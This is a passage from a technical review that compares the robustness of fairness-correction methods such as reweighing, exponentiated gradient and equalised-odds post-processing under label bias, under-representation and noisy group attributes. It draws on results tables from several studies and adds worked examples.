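| Reweighing | 0.116 ± 0.000 | 0.088 ± 0.011 | 0.234 ± 0.006 | 0.018 ± 0.009 | 0.077 ± 0.006 | 0.122 ± 0.033 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 0.116 ± 0.000 | 0.039 ± 0.031 | 0.236 ± 0.008 | 0.023 ± 0.011 | 0.075 ± 0.006 | 0.086 ± 0.079 |
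| Exponentiated gradient | 0.117 ± 0.001 | 0.030 ± 0.011 | 0.239 ± 0.008 | 0.027 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.003 | 0.029 ± 0.011 |
| Grid search | 0.120 ± 0.012 | 0.255 ± 0.184 | 0.240 ± 0.027 | 0.102 ± 0.105 | 0.078 ± 0.012 | 0.207 ± 0.149 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.116 ± 0.001 | 0.174 ± 0.175 | 0.247 ± 0.022 | 0.112 ± 0.114 | 0.022 ± 0.001 | 0.022 ± 0.008 |
| GerryFair | 0.117 ± 0.003 | 0.224 ± 0.238 | 0.263 ± 0.031 | 0.024 ± 0.024 | 0.099 ± 0.032 | 0.354 ± 0.245 |
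| Equalised-odds adjustment | 0.227 ± 0.125 | 0.069 ± 0.027 | 0.318 ± 0.074 | 0.074 ± 0.045 | 0.192 ± 0.052 | 0.025 ± 0.017 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.116 ± 0.000 | 0.099 ± 0.054 | 0.261 ± 0.013 | 0.151 ± 0.124 | 0.218 ± 0.042 | 0.219 ± 0.110 |
| Reject-option | 0.394 ± 0.126 | 0.118 ± 0.040 | 0.312 ± 0.031 | 0.098 ± 0.051 | 0.075 ± 0.008 | 0.168 ± 0.043 |

With logistic regression, exponentiated gradient kept the average EOD at or below 0.030 on all five data sets, and its error was never more than 0.010 above the uncorrected classifier's. No other method did both. Adaptive reweighing came close, but on the synthetic data its average EOD was 0.086, with a spread almost as large.

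One of the paper's headline findings is that plain logistic regression trained on the original data often beats fairness methods trained on biased data. Someone who has only biased data doesn't have that option, so the more useful comparison is with logistic regression trained on the same biased data (the "Uncorrected" row). Five methods had a lower average EOD than that row on every data set: the two reweighing methods, exponentiated gradient, the equalised-odds adjustment and reject-option classification (on Bank by only 0.002). The other four each had a higher average EOD than that row on at least two data sets.

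Not all of that harm comes from the injected bias. Some methods were already less fair than logistic regression on the original training data, which the team attributes to their sensitivity to how the data is prepared. The tables' averages combine how well a method did on the original data with how much it worsened as bias was added, so a poor average doesn't prove that biased data caused it. The tables also show only one configuration of each method per base classifier, and a different penalty strength, for example, might have changed prejudice remover's rank.

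The equalised-odds adjustment generally improved fairness but increased the error on all five data sets. It cut the average EOD by about 28% on German Credit and by more than 40% on the other four, where it was also one of the two best methods on SPD. On Bank, the error nearly doubled, from 0.116 to 0.227, and varied widely with the level of bias. Only 3% to 4% of the customers in this data set are 25 or under, so most of the 11-percentage-point increase must have come from mistakes about older customers.

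On German Credit, the adjustment had an average error of 0.318 and reject-option classification had one of 0.312. Both were worse than approving every applicant, which would give an error of 0.30.

The choice of base classifier usually mattered less for the leading methods, but with the support vector machine, exponentiated gradient's error on German Credit rose from 0.239 to 0.261 and its spread from 0.008 to 0.044. Adaptive reweighing's EOD on Adult rose from 0.019 to 0.049.

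### When low unfairness comes from rejecting nearly everybody

Half of the configurations in the Bank table have an error of exactly 0.116, which is, allowing for rounding and data cleaning, the error of always predicting "no". In the two main public versions of the data, 11.3% and 11.7% of customers took out a deposit, so always predicting "no" would have an error of 0.113 or 0.117. The exact figure depends on which incomplete records the team removed.

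Uncorrected logistic regression doesn't reject every customer, because its EOD of 0.120 requires it to accept some. But its error could equal that of rejecting everyone only if it accepts about as many customers incorrectly as correctly. Grid search with the support vector machine comes much closer to rejecting everyone, and almost certainly rejects nearly all customers. It has an error of 0.116, an SPD of 0.002 and an EOD of 0.003, the lowest unfairness in the comparison.

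The same thing probably happened on German Credit and Adult. On German Credit, grid search with the support vector machine had an error of 0.291 and an EOD of 0.021, close to what approving everybody would give. On Adult, its average error was 0.208, its SPD 0.056 and its EOD 0.051, all with large spreads. A classifier that rejected everybody in slightly more than half of the settings and behaved like an ordinary classifier in the rest would give averages and spreads of about this size.

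The Bank results are weak evidence for any method. EOD can't exceed the higher of the two groups' true positive rates, so a classifier that finds few of the positives in both groups must have a small EOD. Low true positive rates could partly explain the small gaps for exponentiated gradient and adaptive reweighing on Bank. Reporting each group's rate next to the gap would show whether they do.

### How severe are the 100 settings?

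Averaging over the whole grid makes the bias look worse than it is in most settings. The cutoff depends on the ratio of β_pos to β_neg, which lies between one half and two in 60 of the 100 settings. In those 60, an ideal classifier that sees the group would use a cutoff between 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 0.5. Ten of them are the uniform settings, which form the diagonals of Sharma and colleagues' heatmaps. Sharma and colleagues cite these as confirmation that equal removal rates leave the best classifier unchanged.

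Only ten settings are as harsh as the loan example with β_pos = 0.25 and every negative kept, so a method could fail in all of them and still have a decent average. These ten matter most to anyone worried about a badly skewed data set.

The reported standard deviation does limit how badly it could fail. If a tenth of the settings average d above the overall mean, the standard deviation must be at least d/3. The average over any ten settings, including the ten harshest, therefore can't exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations. This gives the following ceilings for EOD with logistic regression.

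| Method | COMPAS | Adult | Bank | German Credit | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Reweighing | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The true averages may be well below these ceilings, though a single setting could be above them. Even if all of exponentiated gradient's bad results fell in the ten harshest settings, its gap there would average no more than about 0.10 on any data set. However, the tables can't rule out a serious failure of adaptive reweighing on the synthetic data or of ordinary reweighing on COMPAS.

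The paper defines stability as a low average with a low spread, and highlights the three lowest values in each column. This is a crude way to rank methods. In Adult's error column, for example, several configurations lie within half a percentage point of each other, while the EOD column contains tenfold differences, so a top-three place means much less for error than for EOD.

They also argue that adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient stay stable on measures they weren't trained for. EOD is a less independent test of this than SPD, because both methods enforced equalised odds, which includes equal opportunity. Exponentiated gradient still does well on SPD, with a smaller average than the uncorrected classifier on all five data sets and a spread of 0.003 on Adult.

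### Prejudice remover's strange error rates

Prejudice remover misclassified about 65% of COMPAS defendants, which is worse than random guessing. Its error barely changed, with a spread of 0.024, about the same as for calibrated equalised odds. The thesis nevertheless treats the method as unstable because its results lie outside the plot. An error that stays this far above 50% suggests that the classifier learned a real pattern but that its predicted labels were swapped.

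A plausible cause is the way the toolkit's code handles labels. In IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.inprocessing.prejudice_remover* (2018), the method recodes the favourable label as 1 before training and does not convert its predictions back to the original coding. This is harmless where the favourable label is already 1. In AIF360's version of COMPAS, however, the favourable outcome, not reoffending, is coded as 0. A prediction that someone will not reoffend would therefore come back as 1, which in this data means that the person did reoffend.

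This inference holds only if the experiment used the same coding and the toolkit behaved the same way. If so, reversing the predictions would lower the error to 0.346, close to that of the other methods. SPD and EOD would not change, because swapping every "yes" and "no" turns each group's rate into one minus that rate, which leaves the gap the same size. A coding error would therefore explain only why prejudice remover did worse than chance. It would still be the least fair method on COMPAS, with average gaps of 0.303 and 0.246 and large spreads.

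On the synthetic data, prejudice remover was the best method, with an error of 0.022 against 0.075 for uncorrected logistic regression. The data suits it unusually well because each group has its own randomly drawn centres for positives and negatives, so the best dividing line runs in a different direction in each group. Prejudice remover can represent both lines because it has separate weights for each group, which a logistic regression with one set of weights can't do.

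The synthetic data also shows why SPD must be interpreted carefully. Prejudice remover classifies about 98% of people correctly and still has an SPD of 0.296, so the true base rates of the two groups must differ by roughly that much. No method could bring SPD close to zero here without misclassifying many people. The equalised-odds adjustment reduced it to 0.187 but misclassified about 19% of people.

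### Fourteen women in German Credit

Reweighing had its best result on German Credit, with an EOD of 0.018 compared with 0.103 without correction. German Credit is also by far the smallest data set. As researchers usually code it, 201 of the 1,000 applicants are women with good credit. The team kept 70% of each combination of group and label for training, including about 141 of these women. At β_pos = 0.1, about 14 of them remain. If β_neg is also 0.1, about eight women with bad credit remain, so the classifier has to learn everything specific to women from about 22 people.

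The test set is also small, with about 60 women and 150 men who are good risks. Changing one decision about a woman moves the true positive rate for women by 1.7 percentage points, which is nearly as large as reweighing's EOD. A classifier that truly finds 90% of the good risks in both groups would still show an average gap of about 0.04 by chance on a test set this size. The differences between reweighing, adaptive reweighing, GerryFair and exponentiated gradient, which range from 0.018 to 0.027, are too small to rank these methods. The advantage of all four over no correction is more convincing, because all the methods were tested on the same applicants. But the printed spreads don't include the uncertainty from the small test set, because the experiment used the same one throughout.

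*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that users can't recover an applicant's sex from this data, although a documentation error led them to believe they could. Groups defined by sex may therefore be inaccurate.

### Label bias appears only in the plots

The team reports the label-bias results only in scatter plots, with no table of averages or spreads, and omits them from the heatmaps. The claim that the three favoured methods also withstand label bias is based on how closely their points cluster.

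That is a serious gap in the evidence, because the two best methods both enforced equalised odds, which in theory should suffer more from wrong labels than from missing records. It is somewhat reassuring that the 2023 account plots EOD, the thesis plots the equalised-odds measure, and the authors reach the same verdict from both. But readers can't tell from a plot whether the gap at ν = 0.9 was 0.03 or 0.06, or how much accuracy the methods lost in getting there. Sharma links to the code for the experiment, so anyone with enough computing time could produce the missing table.

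## Do tests with other data, biases and methods agree?

In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, exponentiated gradient and the two reweighing methods did better than post-processing. Other researchers have damaged features, group attributes and labels in ways that comparison did not cover, and one team ranked post-processing above pre- and in-processing.

### Wrong and missing values

That team is Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*. They tested 18 variants of 13 fairness methods and judged post-processing the most robust family. For this test they corrupted the COMPAS training data in three ways:

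1. They swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions.
2. They rescaled the convictions and added noise to the ages.
3. They deleted values of race and of the label, risk of reoffending, and filled the gaps with standard software.

Each time, the errors hit half of the African-American defendants and a tenth of everyone else.

| Methods | Change in accuracy | Change in the fairness measure the method targets |
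|---|---|---|
| Post-processing, wrong features | Not given separately | No significant change |
| Post-processing, missing race and labels | Down 2–5% | Down 5–10% |
| Pre- and in-processing, aiming at demographic parity | Mostly down 5–10% | Usually within 5% of the clean result |
| Pre- and in-processing, aiming at equal error rates | Mostly down 5–10% | Down 8–20% |

Both teams tested the same three post-processing methods: the equalised-odds adjustment, calibrated equalised odds and reject-option classification. The choice of methods therefore can't explain the disagreement with the toolkit comparison, but the kind of error explains much of it. Post-processing uses predictions, groups and labels, but not the features. The first two corruptions left race and labels intact, so they mostly damaged information that only pre- and in-processing methods use. Sharma and colleagues instead changed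 the labels or the mix of people and left every feature alone.

Post-processing did lose fairness under the third corruption, the one closest to label bias. But label bias turns positives into negatives, whereas a program that fills gaps with the most common answer does so whether the true answer was positive or negative. The table also doesn't show which family copes best with wrong labels, because Islam and colleagues report each method on the corrupted version that hurt it most. The losses of pre- and in-processing may therefore come from wrong features.

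They call post-processing robust "by design", which is a little too strong. Suppose a fault scrambles the features in half of the disadvantaged group's training records, and the classifier accepts a random half of the people with scrambled records. Its true and false positive rates on correct records are 80% and 20% in both groups, but the disadvantaged group's recorded rates become 65% and 35%. The equalised-odds adjustment then worsens the advantaged group's decisions until its rates are also 65% and 35%. For new people with correct features, the disadvantaged group's rates return to 80% and 20%, so the adjustment creates a gap of 15 percentage points in each rate. The COMPAS test shows only that such damage was small in that case.

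"Robust" here also means a small change from the result on clean data, which may itself have been poor. On clean data, post-processing was on average 2–5% less accurate than pre- and in-processing methods with the same fairness target. In the toolkit comparison too, the equalised-odds adjustment improved fairness but reduced accuracy. The two comparisons therefore agree more than their main findings suggest.

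That loss of accuracy may come from the particular methods rather than from post-processing itself. Cruz and Hardt found that neither pre- nor in-processing gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than setting separate thresholds for each group on one of the best available classifiers. Their benchmark used ordinary data sets without injected bias, so it provides evidence about accuracy rather than robustness.

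Islam and colleagues did not test exponentiated gradient, the winner of the toolkit comparison, so their result for in-processing is little evidence about how it would perform. They did test a pre-processing method by Kamiran and Calders, the inventors of reweighing. It lost only 2–4% of its accuracy, but Islam and colleagues attribute this to the method already sacrificing a lot of accuracy for fairness on clean data.

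### Errors in the group attribute

Organisations often guess people's sex or ethnicity from names or photographs, and some guesses are wrong. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) tested 14 classifiers under this kind of error. They used two sets of Californian census records, on public health insurance and employment, plus data on law-school admissions and hospital readmissions. They flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, repeated every setting ten times and measured fairness using people's true sex.

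| Type of method | Did consistently well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fairness methods | Reweighing, exponentiated gradient | Reject-option classification, calibrated equalised odds, learned fair representations |
| Built for noisy group data | Private learning | Modified distributionally robust optimisation, soft group assignments |
| Trained without group data | Adversarially reweighted learning | Distributionally robust optimisation, on two data sets |

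Private learning adds noise to the group attribute to protect privacy and corrects for it during training. Adversarially reweighted learning uses a second network to find the kinds of people the classifier makes the most mistakes on, and gives them more weight. The two unsuccessful methods built for noise failed mainly because their accuracy was poor on all four data sets.

There is a simple reason why a fairness constraint can survive this kind of error. If the two groups are equally large and the flips are random, then

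$$\text{recorded gap} = (1-2p) \times \text{true gap}$$

With p = 0.2, true acceptance rates of 50% and 30% are recorded as 46% and 34%. The recorded gap is smaller than the true one, but a classifier that closes it completely also closes the true gap, provided its decisions don't depend on the recorded group. Exponentiated gradient met that condition because it did not use sex when making predictions. If a classifier is allowed to leave a small recorded gap, the true gap can be larger. At p = 0.4, a recorded gap of 0.01 means a true gap of 0.05.

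This argument doesn't apply to reweighing, which removes only the difference in base rates that appears between the recorded groups. At p = 0.5, recorded sex is pure noise, so all the weights are close to 1 and reweighing is nearly the same as ordinary training. If it still looks fair, the data needed little correction. That seems plausible here, because uncorrected logistic regression and random forests already came close to equalised odds on the law-school and hospital data before any noise was added. The settings above 0.5 are also less extreme than they look. At p = 0.9, nearly everyone's sex is recorded wrongly, so the group labels have mostly been swapped, and a swap makes no difference to a method that treats both groups symmetrically.

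The fairness measure can also understate unfairness. Ghosh and colleagues average the gaps in true and false positive rates without taking absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions offset each other. The loan classifier from the first section had an equalised-odds measure of 0.15, but it would score only 0.05 on this measure.

Reject-option classification gave unfair results on all four data sets at every noise level, but even without noise, it and calibrated equalised odds were the least fair of the ordinary methods. The study is therefore stronger evidence against those two methods than evidence that noise makes them fail. Its results favour the same methods as the toolkit comparison, although the study changed no labels and removed nobody from the data.

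### When the bias depends on a feature

The simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a thesis by Joachim Baumann, are more useful for choosing a fairness target than for ranking pre-, in- and post-processing methods. Baumann and four co-authors simulated 100,000 people per experiment and trained random forests on two thirds of them. They compared two remedies, leaving group membership out of the data and post-processing with a separate threshold for each group.

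The team distinguishes historical bias, a real difference between groups caused by past injustice, from measurement bias, a difference that exists only in the records. In their college-admissions example, one group's test scores are lower either because past injustice lowered its members' skills or because the test understates their skills, which are equal to the other group's. The same distinction applies to labels.

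| Bias | Leaving out the group | Demographic parity thresholds | Equal opportunity thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, in a feature | No effect | Equal acceptance, with accuracy falling as bias grows | Equal true positive rates, but larger gaps on some other measures |
| Measurement, in a feature | Creates unfairness and lowers accuracy | Little to correct | Little to correct |
| Historical, in the label | Equal acceptance | Equal acceptance, with accuracy falling as bias grows | Equal true positive rates |
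| Measurement, in the label | Works | Works if everyone in the group is affected alike | Fails |

In the second row, there is little to correct because a classifier that uses a person's group as an input can learn to adjust for the understated scores. Without that input, it treats the scores as accurate.

The last row differs from Blum and Stangl's proof that equal opportunity can recover the best rule under label bias because the two assume different labelling errors. Blum and Stangl mislabel positives at random. In Baumann's simulation, every disadvantaged person has a hidden creditworthiness score, the bias lowers all these scores by the same amount, and anyone whose score drops below the cutoff gets a bad label. The mislabelled people are therefore mostly borderline cases, and the positives who keep their label are easier to recognise than those who lose it. This makes the disadvantaged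 group's recorded true positive rate too high, so equalising the recorded rates leaves a gap between the groups' actual rates. Equal opportunity failed for the same reason in the earlier loan example where only the second block had wrong labels.

Demographic parity works in this simulation because the two groups are equally creditworthy and a uniform shift doesn't change anyone's rank within the group. In a further experiment, the team made the bias depend on income. Women below the median salary tended to lose their good label, while women above it tended to gain one. Separate thresholds still equalised the acceptance rates but did little for the other fairness measures, because the bias had changed how women ranked against each other, which no threshold can correct. Leaving out sex continued to work, but only because the other features were unrelated to sex. If they had been strong proxies,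 the classifier could have inferred sex from them.

The team also removed people at random, which made no difference to fairness even when the smaller group was a hundredth the size of the larger one, or about 500 people. This fits the other evidence on uniform under-representation, but the test was easy because the same rule linked features to labels in both groups, so the classifier could learn it from the larger one. Keeping mainly the low earners of one group produced large gaps. However, the removal apparently applied to the test data too, so the gaps partly reflect who was left and don't show how a classifier trained on the reduced data would treat the full population.

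### Fairness and accuracy can rise together

Most fairness papers report that fairer classifiers are less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan showed in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) that biased test labels can create this trade-off. They simulated a version of COMPAS in which the true labels were unrelated to group membership, then added label bias. They trained classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored on the biased labels, but more accurate when scored on the true labels.

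The reason is partly arithmetic. If two groups have the same share of positives and a classifier accepts a larger share of one group than of the other, some of its decisions must be wrong. The share of wrong decisions is at least the SPD multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. In the loan example, where 40% of applicants are disadvantaged, an SPD of 0.30 means that at least 12% of decisions are mistakes. Closing the gap removes this minimum but doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes because, as Wick and colleagues point out, a classifier that decides at random is also perfectly fair.

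Their own method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{training loss} + \eta\,(\bar p_{d} - \bar p_{a})^2$$

p̄ is the average predicted probability of the favourable label in each group, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The method computes these averages on a large, separate, unlabelled sample, so wrong labels can't distort the penalty directly. If that sample is representative, missing training records can't distort it directly either. This is the method that held up under selection bias in the discussion of Favier and colleagues' theory.

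According to a reviewer's comments on its NeurIPS page, the main weaknesses of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) are that all the data was synthetic and that the method depends on unlabelled data that is itself fair, which may be hard to find. Wick and colleagues acknowledge their central assumption, that the groups' true base rates are equal. Where these rates differ, enforcing demographic parity can lower accuracy on the true labels as well.

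The same reversal appeared in the real school data of Defrance and colleagues, described earlier, with four pre-processing, five in-processing and one post-processing method.

### Methods built for wrong labels

Newer methods try to identify the bad labels or work around them, and researchers have tested several on images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, propose Fair-BADS, which learns how much to trust each training image. It looks for model settings and image weights that together keep three quantities small:

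- the classifier's loss on the training images, with each image counted according to its weight
- its loss on a small reference set with unbiased labels
- the distance between the average weight and a chosen target

Images whose labels conflict with the reference set tend to get less weight. Fair-BADS weights images separately for each group. It keeps 20 candidate solutions per group and pulls the groups' solutions towards a common centre. The three versions differ in how they measure distance from that centre.

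The team added label bias at levels of 0.2 and 0.4 to three collections of face photographs, then trained classifiers to recognise gender in them. They grouped the photographs by race in UTKFace and FairFace and by heavy make-up in LFW-A. These are the results at 0.4, averaged over three runs.

| Method | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace EOD | LFW-A accuracy | LFW-A EOD | FairFace accuracy | FairFace EOD |
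|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.770 | 0.291 | 0.821 | 0.192 | 0.656 | 0.402 |
| FairBatch (adjusts sampling) | 0.721 | 0.294 | 0.780 | 0.182 | 0.629 | 0.357 |
| FERM (fairness penalty) | 0.780 | 0.296 | 0.829 | 0.130 | 0.628 | 0.422 |
| BLO (data selection) | 0.726 | 0.286 | 0.798 | 0.185 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| BADS (data selection) | 0.751 | 0.303 | 0.834 | 0.122 | 0.632 | 0.400 |
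| Fair-BADS, Wasserstein version | 0.787 | 0.309 | 0.859 | 0.052 | 0.662 | 0.350 |
| Fair-BADS, f-divergence version | 0.786 | 0.286 | 0.859 | 0.079 | 0.663 | 0.335 |

On LFW-A, the Wasserstein version cut the EOD by almost three quarters and made fewer mistakes. On UTKFace, no method improved the EOD by more than 0.005, which is well below the standard deviation between runs of about 0.03. At the lower bias level, the uncorrected classifier had the smallest EOD there, at 0.088, while the three versions of Fair-BADS ranged from 0.116 to 0.286.

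Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the Wasserstein version significantly beats BADS on UTKFace in accuracy and fairness at both bias levels. That can't hold for equal opportunity at 0.4, where the Wasserstein version's gap is slightly larger than that of BADS. They also don't state in the main text whether the test labels stayed clean, which matters a great deal in a study of label bias.

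An organisation with biased records may not have an unbiased reference set. The team tried replacing the reference set on LFW-A with predictions from CLIP, a general-purpose image model trained on other data. At a bias of 0.4, this raised the Wasserstein version's EOD from 0.052 to 0.095, still half that of the uncorrected classifier. At a bias of 0.2, using CLIP was not clearly fairer than using no correction. CLIP may also have its own biases, which would then become part of the reference.

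Parikh and colleagues studied segmentation, in which a model outlines an object in an image. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as a percentage of the total area the two cover. In 30,000 face images, they shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They also used microscope images of cells and photographs of skin, where the biased group had looser outlines drawn in a different style. The table gives the gap in overlap between groups, in percentage points, measured against the better outlines.

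| Correction | Faces, half the women's outlines wrong | Cells | Skin, half of the darker-skin group reassigned looser outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Fairness penalties | 5.6–5.8 | 3.4–3.6 | 13.1–13.9 |
| Making the groups' internal features alike | 5.5–6.7 | 3.7–3.9 | 13.0–13.9 |
| Training methods for noisy labels | 5.8–7.9 | 3.7–5.0 | 14.6–14.7 |
| Subgroup conditioning (their method) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

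None of the standard corrections narrowed the gap on the face images. A penalty for demographic parity compares how much of the image the model marks in each group, and a model can match those amounts without putting the edges in the right place. A penalty for equalised odds relies on the faulty outlines. On the skin images, the standard corrections did reduce the gap, by a quarter to a third, but they lowered average overlap by one to two points.

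Subgroup conditioning keeps group information instead of suppressing it. During training, the model learns separate adjustments to its internal features for each group, which can capture how that group's images were outlined. When making predictions, it applies the adjustments learned for the group with the better outlines to everyone. When all the women's outlines were wrong, this cut the gap on faces from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

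However, someone has to know which group has the better outlines. An automatic version chooses the group that the model fits most easily early in training. When half the women's outlines in the face data were wrong, this version narrowed the gap only from 5.5 to 4.2. A group can also be easy to fit because its images are simpler, and if every group has bad outlines, the method will reproduce one group's errors for every group.

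An organisation with only faulty outlines also would not know whether a correction had worked. When Parikh and colleagues raised the share of wrong outlines from 50% to 75%, the true gap on the faces grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points, but the gap measured against the faulty outlines shrank from 11.4 to 10.0.

### The results side by side

None of these studies tested all three families under selective under-representation or random label flips, so none repeats the toolkit comparison. Only Islam and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues compared all three families under injected errors. Their results differ, but they tested different flaws in the data.

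| Study | Flaw in the data | Methods compared | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Wrong features; missing race and labels | 18 variants from all three families | Post-processing, judged by how little its fairness changed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Wrong group attribute | Seven ordinary fairness methods from all three families, five newer ones and two uncorrected classifiers | Reweighing (pre-processing) and exponentiated gradient (in-processing), along with two newer methods |
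| *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* | Historical, measurement and representation bias | Leaving out the group; post-processing | No ranking of families; for biased labels, leaving out the group or demographic parity thresholds |
| Wick and colleagues | Label bias and selection bias | Fairness methods including their own penalty on unlabelled data | Their penalty (in-processing), the only one to cope with both |
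| Zhang and colleagues | Label bias in face photographs | Data selection, adjusted sampling and a fairness penalty | Data selection during training, but with no clear gain in EOD on UTKFace |
| Parikh and colleagues | Badly drawn outlines | In-processing methods of several kinds | Subgroup conditioning on faces and skin; little difference on cells |

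## Which design features go with robustness?

Knowing whether a method is pre-, in- or post-processing does little to predict these mixed results, and theory gives a reason to expect that. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, for several common fairness constraints, all three approaches can produce the most accurate fair classifier. Pre-processing does so by changing the proportions of the training data, in-processing by weighting the training loss, and post-processing by moving a finished classifier's cutoffs.

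### One rule by three routes

For demographic parity, the optimal rule accepts people whose recorded probability of being a positive exceeds their group's cutoff:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2p_a} \qquad\qquad c_d = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2p_d}$$

Here p_a and p_d are the two groups' shares of the data, and λ is a single number just large enough to close the gap.

In the four-block loan population, label bias of ν = 0.4 lowers the disadvantaged blocks' recorded probabilities to 0.54, 0.42, 0.18 and 0.06. An ordinary classifier then accepts half of the advantaged group but only a quarter of the disadvantaged group. To close the gap, it must also accept the second disadvantaged block, which has 42 recorded positives and 58 recorded negatives. Any λ between 0.064 and 0.24 achieves this. For example, λ = 0.12 gives cutoffs of 0.60 for the advantaged group and 0.35 for the disadvantaged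 group.

| Route | Calculation for the second disadvantaged block | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the cutoff | 0.42 is above 0.35 | Accept |
| Weighting the loss | Accepting costs 58 × 0.35 = 20.3; rejecting costs 42 × 0.65 = 27.3 | Accept |
| Changing the proportions | 27.3 positives and 20.3 negatives, so 57% positives | Accept |

The three calculations agree because η(1 − c) is larger than (1 − η)c exactly when η is larger than c. Each leads to accepting the top two blocks of both groups, which is also the best rule on the true labels.

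The equivalence assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit each group separately. It fails for a logistic regression that uses the same coefficients for every group. Giving one group's records more weight pulls those coefficients towards that group's pattern, whereas moving a cutoff doesn't change them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the three approaches also lead to the same rule on biased data, even if that rule is wrong for the true population.

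Zeng and colleagues tested matched pre-, in- and post-processing methods on artificial data, using logistic regression and 10,000 training records. When the target gap in acceptance rates was zero, each method had an average gap of 0.013 and an accuracy of 0.722, compared with 0.727 for the ideal rule. The methods' results differed when they were tested with small neural networks on real data. On Adult, with a target of zero, the gap was 0.008 with resampled data, 0.017 with a weighted loss and 0.006 with adjusted cutoffs. On COMPAS, with a target of 0.06, the gap was 0.056 with resampling and 0.087 with the weighted loss.

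This data had no injected bias and the three versions aimed at the same rule, so the differences must come from estimation and implementation. For example, the resampling and weighted-loss versions adjusted λ while the network was still learning, whereas the cutoff version adjusted it afterwards. Reusing most of the previous sample at each step also gave steadier results than drawing a fresh one.

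The nine methods in the toolkit comparison differ in several features at once, as the next table shows. Its last column gives each method's largest standard deviation in EOD on any of the five data sets, with logistic regression. The uncorrected classifier's figure is 0.111.

| Method | Retrains in response to measured gaps | Random decisions | Target depends on the label | Needs the group at prediction | Largest EOD spread |
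|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.022 |
| Reweighing | No | No | No | No | 0.037 |
| Equalised-odds adjustment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.045 |
| Reject-option | No | No | Not stated | Yes | 0.051 |
| Adaptive reweighing | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.079 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.124 |
| Prejudice remover | No | No | No | Yes | 0.175 |
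| Grid search | No | No | Not stated | No | 0.184 |
| GerryFair | Yes | Depends on the implementation | Not stated | No | 0.245 |

No column distinguishes the robust methods from the rest. Nine methods are too few to separate the effects of features that overlap this much, so the case for each feature has to rest on how it works and on evidence from elsewhere.

### Repeated reweighting

Ordinary reweighing sets its weights once, from base rates, and doesn't adjust them in response to the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues explain that this can fail because the features may still depend on the group even if the label doesn't in the adjusted training data, and the predictions will then differ between groups too. Adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient measure the gap between groups after each round and retrain. This feedback can compensate for a base classifier that responds too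 weakly or too strongly to the weights.

The best evidence for feedback is that adaptive reweighing left a much smaller average EOD on Adult than ordinary reweighing. Agarwal and colleagues also found that ordinary reweighing often left a substantial gap on data without injected bias. But in the toolkit comparison, adaptive reweighing targeted equalised odds and ordinary reweighing targeted demographic parity, so some of the difference in EOD may reflect their different targets.

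Sharma suggests that methods based on reweighting may be stable under many kinds of bias. Grid search is a counterexample, because each of its candidates is a classifier trained on reweighted records. If reweighting helps at all, the benefit probably comes from retraining in response to measured violations. Yet GerryFair also does this, and it had the largest spread of all. Such retraining can only be as good as the recorded gap it responds to, and label bias distorts that gap when the target includes false positive rates.

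### Randomisation

Exponentiated gradient was stable and grid search, its deterministic relative, was not, from which Sharma infers that randomness might help when data is biased.

Randomness can certainly help accuracy. Agarwal and Deshpande, in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example that works out as follows for 800 loan applicants. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not the Alekh Agarwal behind exponentiated gradient.)

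| Applicants | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, features X | 400 | 300 |
| Disadvantaged, features X | 200 | 100 |
| Disadvantaged, features Y | 200 | 0 |

A deterministic classifier must treat all 400 advantaged applicants alike because they have the same features. Under demographic parity, it must then accept everybody or reject everybody, and either choice makes 400 mistakes. A randomised classifier can accept half of the advantaged applicants at random, along with the 200 disadvantaged applicants who have features X. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 300.

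The gain comes from the large block of identical applicants. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best rule needs random decisions for at most one set of equally scored people in each group. If scores vary continuously, a cutoff can divide a group at any point, and a deterministic rule does just as well. Their theorems assume the true distribution is known. Sharma cites the paper to support the robustness of randomised methods, but its results are about accuracy, not biased training data.

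Randomisation could still plausibly add stability. In the earlier loan example with ν = 0.75, two neighbouring grid candidates had gaps of 35 percentage points in opposite directions. A slight change in the data could make grid search jump from one candidate to the other, while a mixture of the two could shift gradually.

The toolkit comparison can't test this explanation, because exponentiated gradient and grid search differ in other ways:

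- Exponentiated gradient finds its penalties through feedback, and grid search takes them from a preset list that may be too coarse.
- Grid search picks its winner by error and unfairness on the biased records.
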